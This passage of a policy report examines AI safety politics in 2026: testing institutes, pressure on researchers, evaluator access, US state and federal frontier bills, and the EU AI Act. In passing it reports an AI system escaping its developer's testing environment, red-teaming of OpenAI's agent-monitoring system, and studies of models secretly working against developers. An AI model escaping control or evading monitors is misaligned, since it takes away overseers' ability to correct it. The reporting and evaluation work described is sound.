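| Legal mandate | No statute; the Commerce Department and presidential orders set its tasks | No statute; ministers set its tasks |
| Funding | $10 million a year, plus a $10 million loan over two years | Roughly $80–90 million a year |
| Leadership | One director forced out and another resigned in 2026; NIST's head is acting director | Interim director appointed in September 2025; technology chief also advises the prime minister |
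| Access to models | Voluntary agreements | Voluntary agreements |
| Freedom to publish | Officials reportedly ordered a halt in June 2026; some reports on Chinese models still appeared | Findings on American and Chinese models have appeared in 2026 |

The clearest difference between the British and American testers in 2026 is in how much the public has learned from them about American models. Transformer reports that OpenAI's safety document for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos 5 and Fable 5 each list several vulnerabilities found by the British institute and none found by the American centre. This is good evidence that the British testers find real faults and that some of these become public. It is weaker evidence that they are free to publish, because the companies wrote the documents and could choose what to include. The American centre may have found fewer faults, or reported them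 only in private. Transformer favours a stronger American centre, and its main funder is Coefficient Giving, the grant-maker formerly called Open Philanthropy.

Some American lawmakers want to move the centre as well as fund it. The draft by Obernolte and Trahan would take it out of NIST but keep it in the Commerce Department, where it would oversee a licensing system for private auditors. Frontier developers would have to use a licensed auditor but would not have to follow its advice. Others have discussed moving the centre to the Energy, State or Defense Department, partly because the Commerce Department exists to promote economic growth and may not welcome findings that slow the industry down. The Defense Department has military expertise, but it also buys frontier models and is still in court with one of the companies that the centre tests.

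## What does politics do to safety research outside government?

Political pressure reaches safety researchers in universities, non-profit groups and companies mostly through the people and organisations that fund them or give them access to models. In March 2025 the US government dropped "AI safety" from the skills it wanted in partner scientists. Later that year OpenAI sent legal demands to at least seven non-profit groups that had criticised it. Some researchers say they or their colleagues have become more cautious. There is much less evidence that anyone has forced a researcher outside government to change a finding.

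### Whom researchers depend on

University researchers often rely on public grants, and the officials who award them can change their priorities after an election. A researcher who expects a topic to fall out of favour may drop it before anyone asks them to, or continue the same work under the name "security".

Evaluators of frontier models depend on the developers, because only developers can give them access to unreleased models and training records. Developers also pay some evaluators. METR, a non-profit that studies how models might escape human control, takes no payment for its evaluations, but Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have given it access to their models and free use of them. A company facing lawsuits, a government inquiry or a sale of shares has more to lose from a damaging report, so political attention can make it more guarded. Safety researchers inside a company are even more exposed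 to pressure from the developer, because it employs them.

Many non-profit groups also depend on a few large donors. METR (2025) said each of its three main lines of work could use about $5 million in 2026, and few donors can give that much. Critics can then attack the research by criticising its donors, as David Sacks did when he pointed to Anthropic's links with Open Philanthropy. Donors influence which questions researchers study, but a study's funding is weak evidence about whether its results are right.

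### The March 2025 instructions

NIST, the standards agency that houses the US testing centre, rewrote its agreement with the centre's partner scientists, removing "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills it expected of them. It also asked them to prioritise "reducing ideological bias, to enable human flourishing and economic competitiveness", as the German Marshall Fund reports. According to EMEA Tribune's *Under Trump, AI Scientists Are Told to Remove ‘Ideological Bias’*, a copy of a Wired report, NIST also dropped work on labelling synthetic content and tracing where content came from.

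Smith (2025) called the change short-sighted, because the earlier agreement had encouraged researchers to look for discrimination in models' output. The administration believed that AI models already had a political slant. Trump said when he signed his order against "woke AI" that July that the government would deal only with AI that pursues "truth, fairness and strict impartiality" (quoted in Michigan Public, 2025). An elected government may set research priorities, and political bias in models is a proper subject for research, but NIST could have added it without removing safety.

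This is the best-documented case of political interference with outside researchers, because readers can compare the old and new wording. Its effect on their work is less certain. Under this type of agreement, the government shares staff and facilities but does not pay its partners, so a scientist could continue the same research with other money. When NIST dropped "safety" from the name of its research consortium in 2026, it required existing members to sign an amendment accepting the changes. But NIST said much of the earlier work would continue, and it restarted a group on chemical and biological security. Research on fairness and synthetic content probably lost more than research on catastrophic risks.

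Cuts to federal grants are harder to connect with AI safety. In April 2025 the National Science Foundation, which funds much of American computer science, announced that it had ended awards on diversity and on misinformation. Those subjects overlap with AI fairness and deepfakes, but hardly with tests of whether a model could help someone build a weapon. Fortune (2025) reported on layoffs threatened at NIST in February 2025, which would have affected the agency's own staff first. Neither case shows that the federal government has defunded research on frontier safety, much of which philanthropists and companies paid for.

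### OpenAI's legal demands

On 19 August 2025, a man brought a subpoena from OpenAI to the home of Tyler Johnston, the founder and only employee of The Midas Project, which monitors AI companies. The subpoena, a legal order to hand over documents or give evidence, sought Johnston's communications with journalists, lawmakers and others. According to *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI* (Field, 2025), his group had published a 50-page report on OpenAI's history.

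A sheriff's deputy served a subpoena from OpenAI on Nathan Calvin of Encode while he and his wife were sitting down to dinner. In a post quoted in Zvi's *OpenAI #15*, Calvin wrote that OpenAI had asked for all his private communications about SB 53, the California safety bill that Encode supported. NBC News counted at least seven groups that had received subpoenas in *OpenAI accused of using legal tactics to silence nonprofits* (2025). The groups described the subpoenas as overly broad and intimidating.

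OpenAI's Jason Kwon replied that the subpoenas were part of the company's lawsuit with Elon Musk, who was challenging its conversion into a more conventional business. He said that Encode had sided with Musk early on, and that OpenAI wanted to find out whether competitors were behind its critics. He also said that using a sheriff was standard procedure, and that OpenAI had commented on SB 53 but not opposed it. The Decoder also reported criticism from Joshua Achiam, who worked at OpenAI.

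Kwon's explanation gives OpenAI a reason to ask Encode about Musk's money, but a weaker reason to ask for everything Calvin had written about a state bill. Johnston said that his group had never spoken to Musk or taken his money, and had criticised him more harshly than it had criticised OpenAI. The subpoenas are on record, but OpenAI's motive for them is still disputed. They did not silence Calvin or Johnston, though Johnston said that insurers had turned his organisation down because of the news coverage. Those refusals could harm a group with one employee more than the subpoena itself.

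OpenAI may also become a donor to groups like these. The Chronicle of Philanthropy reports that some non-profit leaders are uneasy about the OpenAI Foundation, which is worth about $130 billion and shares all but one of its board members with the company.

### Are researchers afraid to speak?

The Pentagon's action against Anthropic led other researchers to warn of a wider chilling effect, in which people keep quiet for fear of punishment. The OpenAI and Google employees who filed a brief supporting Anthropic argued that punishing the company would discourage open discussion of AI's risks and benefits. Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026) lists many other supporters at the D.C. Circuit, including the American Civil Liberties Union, the Cato Institute and 149 former judges. By 22 April, nobody had filed a brief there supporting the government.

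The employees' warning was a prediction, and they made it by criticising the government in public, which suggests that not everyone was afraid to speak out. The June export order affected research more directly by temporarily cutting off Anthropic's foreign staff and outside researchers from its newest models.

The most serious allegations of a chilling effect concern OpenAI. Around the start of October 2026 it fired three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been its main technical contact with METR during the investigation of the Hugging Face attack. He wrote that OpenAI told him it was firing him over how he communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added in a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believed OpenAI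 had really fired him for warning that it was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning.

OpenAI denied this, saying that the three had broken clear rules on sensitive information and that its investigation had found a "significant breach of trust" beyond what they had described. In a statement printed in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, it also said it had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. Without the evidence from that investigation, outsiders can't tell which account is right.

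The firings could frighten other employees even if OpenAI had good cause. Balesni said former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that someone would search their personal phones, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). His account is second-hand and he is in a dispute with the company, but frightened employees are unlikely to speak publicly themselves.

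After investigating the Hugging Face attack, METR and Redwood Research, another safety non-profit, said they had worried about deterring developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents. That worry influenced how they drafted, edited and redacted their report, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*. They changed its structure, emphasis and tone after OpenAI's comments, but said they removed nothing important to their conclusions apart from confidential information. Their admission is the best evidence that dependence on access affects how evaluators write, though it doesn't show that they softened their conclusions.

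Other evidence counts against a general chill. In July 2026, 1,134 employees of frontier developers signed a public letter calling for tools to slow automated AI development (SiliconANGLE, *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development*, 2026). Amodei signed it too, so Anthropic's staff took little risk by signing. METR's criticism of Anthropic in May is a better example. METR (2026) concluded that a section of the company's risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, and questioned its use of a staff survey. Five months later, Anthropic gave METR more access than it gave any other evaluator.

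### Evaluators inside the companies

On 12 September 2026 Amodei pledged to let outside evaluators work inside Anthropic with access similar to an employee's, and Altman promised the same at OpenAI. Anthropic's first choice was Faculty, which belongs to the consultancy Accenture. Anthropic pays for the work and already ran a joint business group with Accenture, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Evaluators had argued in an open letter that anyone in this role should have no other significant business with the developer. Anthropic's own requirements, listed in Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, also rule out financial dependence. Accenture could survive without Anthropic's fees, but it has a commercial reason to keep Anthropic happy.

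The right to publish caused more trouble. Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that as late as 5 October both developers wanted strict control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all its discussions. It said evaluators it already knew could decide what to publish, but it reserved the right to approve reports from new ones. OpenAI said it wanted only to redact confidential information.

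On 15 October Anthropic announced that six METR employees had begun working inside the company. Anthropic can't veto their findings, and they can publicly challenge its redactions, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. OpenAI signed more restrictive agreements with four organisations on 16 November.

| Evaluator and developer | What the evaluator does | Main limits |
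|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Examines risks, incidents and company practices, with access close to that of Anthropic's own risk teams | No customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | Reviews the chemical and biological weapons chapter of a risk report | Needs approval to publish |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Spends four months studying whether models could secretly work against their developers | May hold substantive talks only with approved staff unless OpenAI is involved |
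| METR at OpenAI | Looks for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns by trial and reward | Narrower than the survey METR had proposed |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Spends six weeks checking OpenAI's tests of model behaviour | Can't publish results about internal-only models |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Analyses the inner workings of models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

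OpenAI's terms fall short of Altman's promise. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety group Nightingale, pointed out that none of the assessors could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for this kind of work, that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with them. Zvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* welcomed the choice of organisations but noted that none of them will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments.

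Apollo's contract with OpenAI limits what Apollo can publish in ways the word "independent" doesn't convey. OpenAI may redact evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it separately. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objected that a company under investigation should not have the final say over so much of the inquiry.

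On 22 October, after the firings, METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood had spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's system for monitoring its agents and found several new weaknesses. Balesni had worried that OpenAI would use the firings as an excuse to end its relationship with METR, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). The agreement OpenAI signed with METR in November makes that seem less likely.

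Evaluators embedded at a developer get better evidence but depend on the company for access, because it chooses them and can decline to invite them back. A rule against taking fees, like METR's, removes the financial tie, but someone else then has to pay for the evaluations. The White House Accord calls for independent evaluation without specifying how it should work.

### Protection for testers and whistleblowers

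Researchers who test public models without an invitation risk losing their accounts or facing legal action, because developers' terms forbid some of the methods they need. In March 2024, more than 200 researchers asked for a "safe harbor" for responsible testing, according to ReadWrite's *200 AI researchers urge OpenAI, Google, Meta to allow safety checks*. This would stop developers from punishing unwelcome tests of public products, but it would not give researchers access to unreleased models or pay their salaries.

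It also would not stop a company from quietly changing what a tester sees. In June 2026 Anthropic planned to make Fable 5 perform worse for people trying to develop frontier AI, without telling them. It withdrew the policy after criticism, as reported in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*. The policy was aimed at the training of competing models, but a safety researcher affected by a hidden limit could mistake it for a weakness in the model. Only a duty to disclose such limits would solve that problem.

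Developers have the most power over the people they employ, and whistleblower rules protect those people. In June 2024 more than a dozen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter asking companies not to retaliate against people who disclose risks publicly after internal channels fail. About half stayed anonymous. OpenAI said it already had an anonymous hotline and a board safety committee, according to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' open letter calls for whistleblower protections* (2024). Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had recently abandoned a policy under which departing employees could lose their shares.

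California's SB 53 offers partial protection. It requires large developers to provide an anonymous reporting channel. It also forbids retaliation against employees responsible for managing serious risks if they report a catastrophic danger to the state attorney general, federal authorities, or managers and colleagues with power to act. That list omits outside evaluators such as METR, so the law would not clearly protect an employee fired for talking to them, which is what Korbak and Balesni say happened. The German Marshall Fund notes that New York's RAISE Act differs on this point, partly because the state's existing whistleblower law may already apply.

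### Who else could pay?

"To a degree, the problem, as always, is money," Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC. One answer is for every developer to contribute to a pooled fund, which an independent board would use to pay evaluators. No developer could then cut off a particular critic's salary, and non-profits would depend less on their large donors. But if contributions were voluntary, developers could still withdraw together, and a board full of industry representatives would leave developers in control of evaluators' pay.

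Public funding would free evaluators from depending on developers and philanthropists, but it would expose them to the kind of change that NIST made in March 2025. That risk would be smaller if grants lasted longer than one presidential term and scientists, rather than political appointees, chose the recipients, though Congress could still cut the budget. Neither public nor private funding gives a researcher the right to examine an unreleased model, so even a well-funded evaluator would need the developer's permission unless a law required access.

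## Has politicisation blocked AI regulation or produced it?

Some US states have regulated frontier AI despite political conflict, but so far Democrats govern all of them. California and New York have frontier safety laws, and Illinois legislators passed one in 2026. Members of both parties have sponsored federal bills, but Congress had passed no general law on frontier safety by early December 2026. President Trump's opposition is now a bigger obstacle in Congress than the division between the parties.

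### Should a cause stay out of party politics?

Advocates of AI safety have disagreed for years about whether to keep the subject out of party politics. Those who want to keep it out fear that one party could make opposition to safety rules part of its identity and then block them for decades. They cite gun control as an example. In their account, Americans mostly treated guns as a crime prevention issue until 1977, when activists shifted the National Rifle Association's focus from hunting and marksmanship to defending the right to bear arms. Some states later stopped requiring permits to carry a gun, while others expanded background checks.

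The political scientists Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones described the wider pattern in *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993). For long periods, a small group of agencies, committees and interest groups handles an issue and changes policy gradually. Once the issue becomes a public fight, policy can change suddenly and by a lot. Such a change could remove AI safety rules as easily as add them.

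Other advocates reply that politicians can easily ignore an idea that everyone mildly supports. A party that adopts a cause brings voters, donors and officials to it. The officials can take small administrative steps even when the party lacks the votes for a law. Many major American laws also began as one party's project. In 2010 Democrats passed the Affordable Care Act, which extended health insurance to millions of people, without any Republican votes. Republicans have since let some of its tax credits expire, but the law has survived.

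Climate policy partly supports both sides. In 2009 the House passed a bill to cap carbon emissions, but the Senate never voted on it. Democrats then passed the country's largest climate law in 2022 with no Republican votes, using a budget bill that needed only a simple majority in the Senate. Republicans used another budget bill to end many of that law's tax credits in July 2025. A single party can pass a major law when it holds Congress and the presidency, but the other party may undo much of the law a few years later.

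AI safety rules would be harder to pass through a budget bill. Senate rules keep out provisions that have only an incidental effect on federal spending or revenue, which would probably exclude a requirement to test frontier models. Supporters would therefore need 60 Senate votes. Democrats had that many when the Senate passed the Affordable Care Act, but they will not in 2027.

### The fight over state AI laws

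The Republican budget bill of 2025 originally contained a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026). Only Thom Tillis, a Republican from North Carolina, voted to keep it.

The vote to remove the moratorium makes senators look more united than they were. Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who had championed it, voted for removal after a compromise with Marsha Blackburn failed. Rejecting the moratorium also required less agreement than writing a rule would have, because senators concerned about child safety, states' rights or frontier models could all vote the same way.

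By November, Republicans were seeking support for similar language, as Quinlan (2025) reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*. Party leaders left it out of that year's defence bill, and on 11 December Trump acted without Congress by signing Executive Order 14365. The order required the attorney general to form a task force with the "sole responsibility" of challenging state AI laws. It also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for the part of their federal broadband money not spent on building networks.

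Sanders and Schneier argued in *As the US Midterms Approach, AI Is Going to Emerge* (2026) that the order upset the parties' usual positions. Trump's movement presents itself as populist, but in their view he had helped wealthy technology companies against consumers in both Republican and Democratic states. They thought candidates of either party could take up the consumers' cause, and they welcomed a political fight as a way to make leaders take positions.

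The best-known lawsuits concerned Colorado's AI Act of 2024, which mainly addressed discrimination by AI systems in decisions such as hiring. The Justice Department and Elon Musk's xAI sued. Before any court ruled, the state replaced the act with a law that relies mostly on notices. Governor Jared Polis signed the new law on 14 May 2026. The privacy group EPIC complained that it dropped "many important safety and testing requirements", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026).

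The lawsuits may have led Colorado to act sooner, but they were not the only pressure on it. Polis, a Democrat, expressed doubts about the original act when he signed it, and legislators had already postponed it before Trump issued his order. Because the state changed its law first, the case did not settle how far the federal government can go in challenging state AI laws without a new statute.

On 1 July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission voted 2 to 0 to seek comments on a policy statement under which federal rules would implicitly override a law like Colorado's wherever the two conflict. EPIC replied that the commission has no power to preempt state law. A policy statement sets out an agency's reading of the law, which courts need not accept.

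### What the states passed

Five state bills show how governors and legislatures have handled frontier AI.

| Bill | Main duties for developers | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 (2024) | Write safety plans, keep the ability to shut a model down, undergo outside audits | Newsom vetoed it |
| California SB 53 (2025) | Publish a safety framework, report serious incidents, protect whistleblowers | Newsom signed it |
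| New York RAISE Act (2025) | Publish safety protocols, report serious incidents | Hochul signed it |
| Illinois SB 315 (2026) | Meet transparency and accountability rules for the largest models | The legislature passed it |
| Utah HB 286 (2026) | Publish a safety plan, report incidents within 15 days, face lawsuits from whistleblowers | It failed in the state Senate |

Governor Newsom vetoed California's SB 1047, and Republicans in Washington played no part in its failure. The bill applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train, and Newsom objected that it singled out models by size and cost instead of by how people used them. OpenAI opposed the bill, while Anthropic said that, after amendments, its benefits probably outweighed its costs. The veto is therefore evidence that technology companies can stop a bill within the Democratic Party, without a partisan divide.

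A milder bill, SB 53, fared better the next year. It kept the idea of safety plans but dropped the shutdown requirement and the audits. Anthropic endorsed it, and OpenAI says it did not oppose the bill. California's experience suggests that what a bill demands of developers can matter more than which party supports it.

Trump's order generally did not deter Democratic states. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act later that month, and Illinois legislators passed SB 315 the following year. Connecticut's Democratic governor, Ned Lamont, signed a broad AI law in 2026 even though the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade group, asked him to veto it.

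The order's effect on Republican states may have been greater. Utah's bill failed after the White House attacked it, despite early Republican support. Its author, Doug Fiefia, says he withdrew the bill and will bring it back in the coming session (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). If it fails again, Republican legislators elsewhere may decide that such bills are not worth a quarrel with the president.

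These results support parts of both arguments about party conflict. Democratic-controlled states could act while the federal government did not, and Lau and colleagues note that the party won full control of six more state governments in November 2026. But if mostly Democratic states adopt a frontier safety law, it could come to look like a Democratic policy, which would give Republicans another reason to resist a national version.

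State laws can also push Congress to act. Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which wants mandatory audits for frontier developers, said in an Associated Press report that state action was one reason she had become more hopeful about federal regulation (WPXI, *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms*). Companies that dislike obeying several sets of state rules have a reason to accept a single federal set in their place.

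### The federal bills of 2026

Congress passed no frontier safety law in 2023 or 2024 either, when the parties disagreed less about AI. Its failure to pass one since then cannot be due to party conflict alone. Lawmakers have actually produced more detailed bills since the subject became contentious, some of them with sponsors from both parties. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), a law firm's survey, describes these among others:

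| Bill | Main backers | What it would do |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Jay Obernolte (Republican), Lori Trahan (Democrat) and others from both parties | Require safety frameworks, audits and incident reports, and allow emergency orders |
| AI Agent Accountability Act | Josh Hawley (Republican), Chris Murphy (Democrat) | Allow lawsuits over hacking by AI agents |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Ted Lieu (Democrat) | Require a way to shut systems down, and let the government order a shutdown after some catastrophes |
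| Stop Rogue AI Act | Josh Gottheimer (Democrat) | Set standards for the secure use of AI agents |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Bernie Sanders (independent), Greg Casar and Ro Khanna (Democrats) | Ban superintelligence and pause advanced development until a new agency exists |

The FRONTIER Act is the most developed of these bills. Three Republicans and three Democrats introduced it on 23 July 2026, according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026). Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, explained her support by citing an AI system that had escaped its developer's testing environment that week. The incident had alarmed the bill's sponsors, so political competition was not the only reason for the bill, although Obernolte and Trahan had published a first draft in June, before the incident.

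The bill's requirements increase with the size of the company, as Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) explains:

- Any developer that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations would have to publish a report on the model's abilities and risks and tell the government about critical safety incidents.
- A developer with revenue above $50 million that has spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years would also have to publish and follow a safety framework, and undergo a yearly independent audit.
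- A developer with revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion would also have to hire a licensed verification organisation, which could see its unredacted records at any time.

The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model helping with certain weapons, committing a serious attack or crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping human control. If the commerce secretary found in writing that such a risk was imminent, he could suspend the model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless he made a new finding. The developer could demand a hearing, at which the secretary would have to justify the order.

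These limits would answer much of the criticism of the June action against Anthropic, in which Howard Lutnick restricted two models without published criteria or a right of appeal. The emergency power would also become the only way for federal officials to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. But it might not prevent another export-control letter, since Lutnick's stated concern was that foreign military intelligence users could obtain the models.

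### The price of Republican votes

Federal preemption is the hardest part of the bargain. The June draft, the Great American AI Act, proposed preempting state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Fiefia was among the 203 state lawmakers from 42 states who wrote to oppose it. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, a campaign group, said it "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling", as quoted in the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

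Suppose a federal law gives developers 72 hours to report an incident and a state law gives them 24. If the federal law is a ceiling, the state's stricter deadline no longer applies. If it is a floor, the state can keep its 24-hour deadline, but the federal deadline overrides the law of a state that allows a week.

Obernolte and Trahan narrowed the clause before they introduced the bill. States could no longer impose new duties on developers concerning catastrophic-risk transparency, audits and incident reports, but could still legislate on matters such as child safety and government purchasing. According to Rep. Lori Trahan's office, the change won the support of Public Knowledge, a consumer rights group. But the bill's summary lists SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as targets, so the clause could override much of what the states had achieved.

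The sponsors also left out the earlier draft's whistleblower protections. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a critique of the bill, points out that an employee could still lose their job for reporting a danger through the new federal channel.

After the November elections, Trahan moved to a federal floor, which would let states set stricter rules. Her version would please Democrats and defenders of state laws, but it would take away much of what the industry wanted. CCIA's president, Matt Schruers, argues that conflicting state rules are especially costly for small companies and that the aim is a "harmonized national approach". His group estimates that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, mostly through higher tax revenue from faster AI adoption. That figure depends on the group's own assumptions and is not by itself a reason to prefer a federal ceiling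 on state rules.

Fiefia has suggested a compromise in which the federal government would handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines, while states would keep control of child safety, deepfakes and fraud. This is close to the division in the July bill. Fiefia, a Republican critic of preemption, would therefore accept more of it than Trahan now does, at least for frontier safety.

The election may therefore have produced a stronger bill that is less likely to pass, especially if Obernolte withdraws his support.

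### Four votes, eleven votes, thirty-one votes

Democrats will have 56 senators, including independents who sit with them, and at least 259 representatives. If every member votes and all Democrats agree, a bill needs the following support:

| Step | Votes required | Democratic seats | Republican votes needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass the House | 218 of 435 | 259 | 0 |
| End debate in the Senate | 60 of 100 | 56 | 4 |
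| Override a veto in the House | 290 of 435 | 259 | 31 |
| Override a veto in the Senate | 67 of 100 | 56 | 11 |

The House figure could still change slightly. In late November, NPR's *The midterms were the largest win for either party in 50 years* (2026) reported that the Democrats were on course for 260 seats, which would reduce the Republican votes needed in the House to 30.

A moderate bill seems able to win the votes of four Republican senators. Hawley has co-written AI bills with Democrats, and Wiblin, the podcast host, also counts John Kennedy of Louisiana among the Republican senators who have led calls for action. Overriding a veto would be much harder, especially in the Senate, where a quarter of the 44 Republicans would have to defy the president, compared with fewer than a fifth in the House. Each Democrat who opposes a bill increases the number of Republicans needed by one, and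 Democrats don't agree on a pause or a ban.

Overriding a veto takes a larger coalition than even a recent bipartisan energy bill attracted in either chamber. The Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act would speed up approvals for projects on federal land, including data centres. Two Democrats and two Republicans wrote the Senate version, which passed by 62 to 33. The House approved it on 1 December by 249 to 176, according to KUNC's *Bipartisan BAAJA energy bill passes; heads to Trump's desk* (2026). With the same numbers voting, an override would have taken 64 senators and 284 representatives.

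The bill to help build data centres will probably not need a veto override, because Trump signalled in November that he would sign it. Although many voters had just approved local limits on data centres, the bill was one of the main cross-party achievements of the following weeks. It also tells federal energy regulators to protect households from some of the costs. Bipartisan agreement on AI can therefore favour the industry's expansion as well as its regulation.

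Trump could also change his mind. Before the elections he said he would "veto everything" from a Democratic Congress, but on 20 November he said he might work with Democrats on healthcare (The Rio Times, *US Democrats Prepare to Take Both Chambers*, 2026). Sanders thinks Trump can be persuaded on AI safety because "he changes his mind every day" (McQue, *Regulating AI will be a top priority for congressional Democrats*, 2026). Trump accepted a slimmer AI order in June, but it was voluntary for developers.

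One way to win him over would be to build on his own proposals. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard", along with protections for children and for household electricity bills. States could still enforce general child-protection laws, so the proposal would not override every state law, according to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*. Owen Daniels of Georgetown University told the Associated Press that Democrats might do well to align their bills with this framework, but might then struggle to convince their own voters that they had done enough.

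### Ways round a veto

Congress can attach AI measures to a bill the president badly wants. In early December 2026, lawmakers were trying to add chip export limits to the annual defence bill, after a scandal over Nvidia chief executive Jensen Huang's relationship with a suspected Chinese spy. Republican Speaker Mike Johnson and Democratic leader Hakeem Jeffries both supported the idea. One proposal would permanently ban sales of the most advanced AI chips to China.

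Darrell West of the Brookings Institution argued that Trump would have to sign the defence bill with almost anything in it because he wanted money for the military and the war with Iran. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, which campaigns for AI safeguards, said there was as much as a 65% chance that at least a couple of the chip measures would pass. Both spoke to Marketplace for *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026).

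West is a little overconfident. In December 2020 Trump vetoed the defence bill, partly because it didn't repeal a law that protects internet companies from lawsuits over their users' posts. Congress overrode him within days, by 322 to 87 in the House and 81 to 13 in the Senate. AI measures thus have a much better chance in a defence bill, because most members want the bill to pass even if the president refuses to sign it.

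Opponents of regulation can use the same method, as Republicans did when they put the moratorium in their 2025 budget bill. Success depends on whether both parties' leaders will accept a measure, which favours narrow ones. Chip controls appeal both to people who fear China and to people who fear AI. Wiblin suggests adding money for the US testing centre to such a bill. He also thinks that rules to protect models from theft could win 70 or more Senate votes, and that whistleblower protections, mandatory incident reports and kill switches might attract large majorities too. These are his guesses. In early December, the Associated Press found no clear consensus on which ideas could make it into a final law.

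The Senate must also confirm many senior officials, and from January Democrats will have enough votes to reject nominees on their own. They could use this to seek promises about AI policy before approving a nominee. Trump can respond by leaving acting officials in place, as he has done at the testing centre and in the office of the national cyber director.

Committees can investigate without the president's signature or any Republican votes. Democrats have promised inquiries into chip exports, AI companies' disclosure of safety incidents and the government's use of AI for surveillance. Wiblin wants company employees to answer under oath about which models they are training and whether they have withheld embarrassing safety test results. Such hearings could give Congress the facts it needs to write a better law, but a committee cannot order a developer to test a model or delay its release.

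## Do governments outside the United States show the same pattern?

Governments in Europe and China have also become more involved with frontier developers, but AI safety has not divided their main parties as it has divided American politicians. The European Union regulates developers by law, Britain relies on voluntary agreements, and China approves public AI services and invests in some of the companies behind them. The Trump administration is therefore not alone in wanting to test, promote and restrain frontier AI, but neither the EU nor Britain has had a closely comparable open feud with a developer.

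### What the EU can do to a developer

The EU's AI Act became law in 2024, after the European Parliament approved it by 523 votes to 46. It requires companies that offer general-purpose AI models in the EU, wherever they are based, to document their models, follow EU copyright law and publish a summary of their training data. A model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, one-tenth of the threshold in Biden's order, is presumed to pose "systemic risk". Its developer must also test and secure it, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents.

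These duties began in August 2025, but the EU could not enforce them against developers until 2 August 2026. Enforcement falls to the AI Office, a department of the European Commission, the EU's executive. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes the first two of the Commission's main powers, which come from Articles 91 and 92 of the Act. Articles 93 and 101 add the others. The Commission can:

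- require a developer to hand over documents and other information;
- evaluate a model itself if that information is not enough;
- ask the developer to reduce a risk, restrict the model, or withdraw it from the market;
- fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

A company with a turnover of €20 billion would face a maximum fine of €600 million. The Commission can therefore act against a developer after a release, but the developer doesn't need its approval beforehand.

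The AI Office is no more separate from government than the US testing centre is, but it has a much firmer legal basis. A new commissioner could enforce the Act less strictly but couldn't repeal it without the agreement of the Parliament and the member states, whereas Trump could revoke Biden's reporting rules with only his signature.

The office sent its first formal requests for information within weeks. Mätzler dates them to 24 August in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, while Mondaq gives 29 August. Mätzler's firm represents AI providers in dealings with the office, so he probably had more direct access to the documents. More than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data received questions about copyright and transparency. A separate set of questions covered security, outside evaluation and the monitoring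 of models after release.

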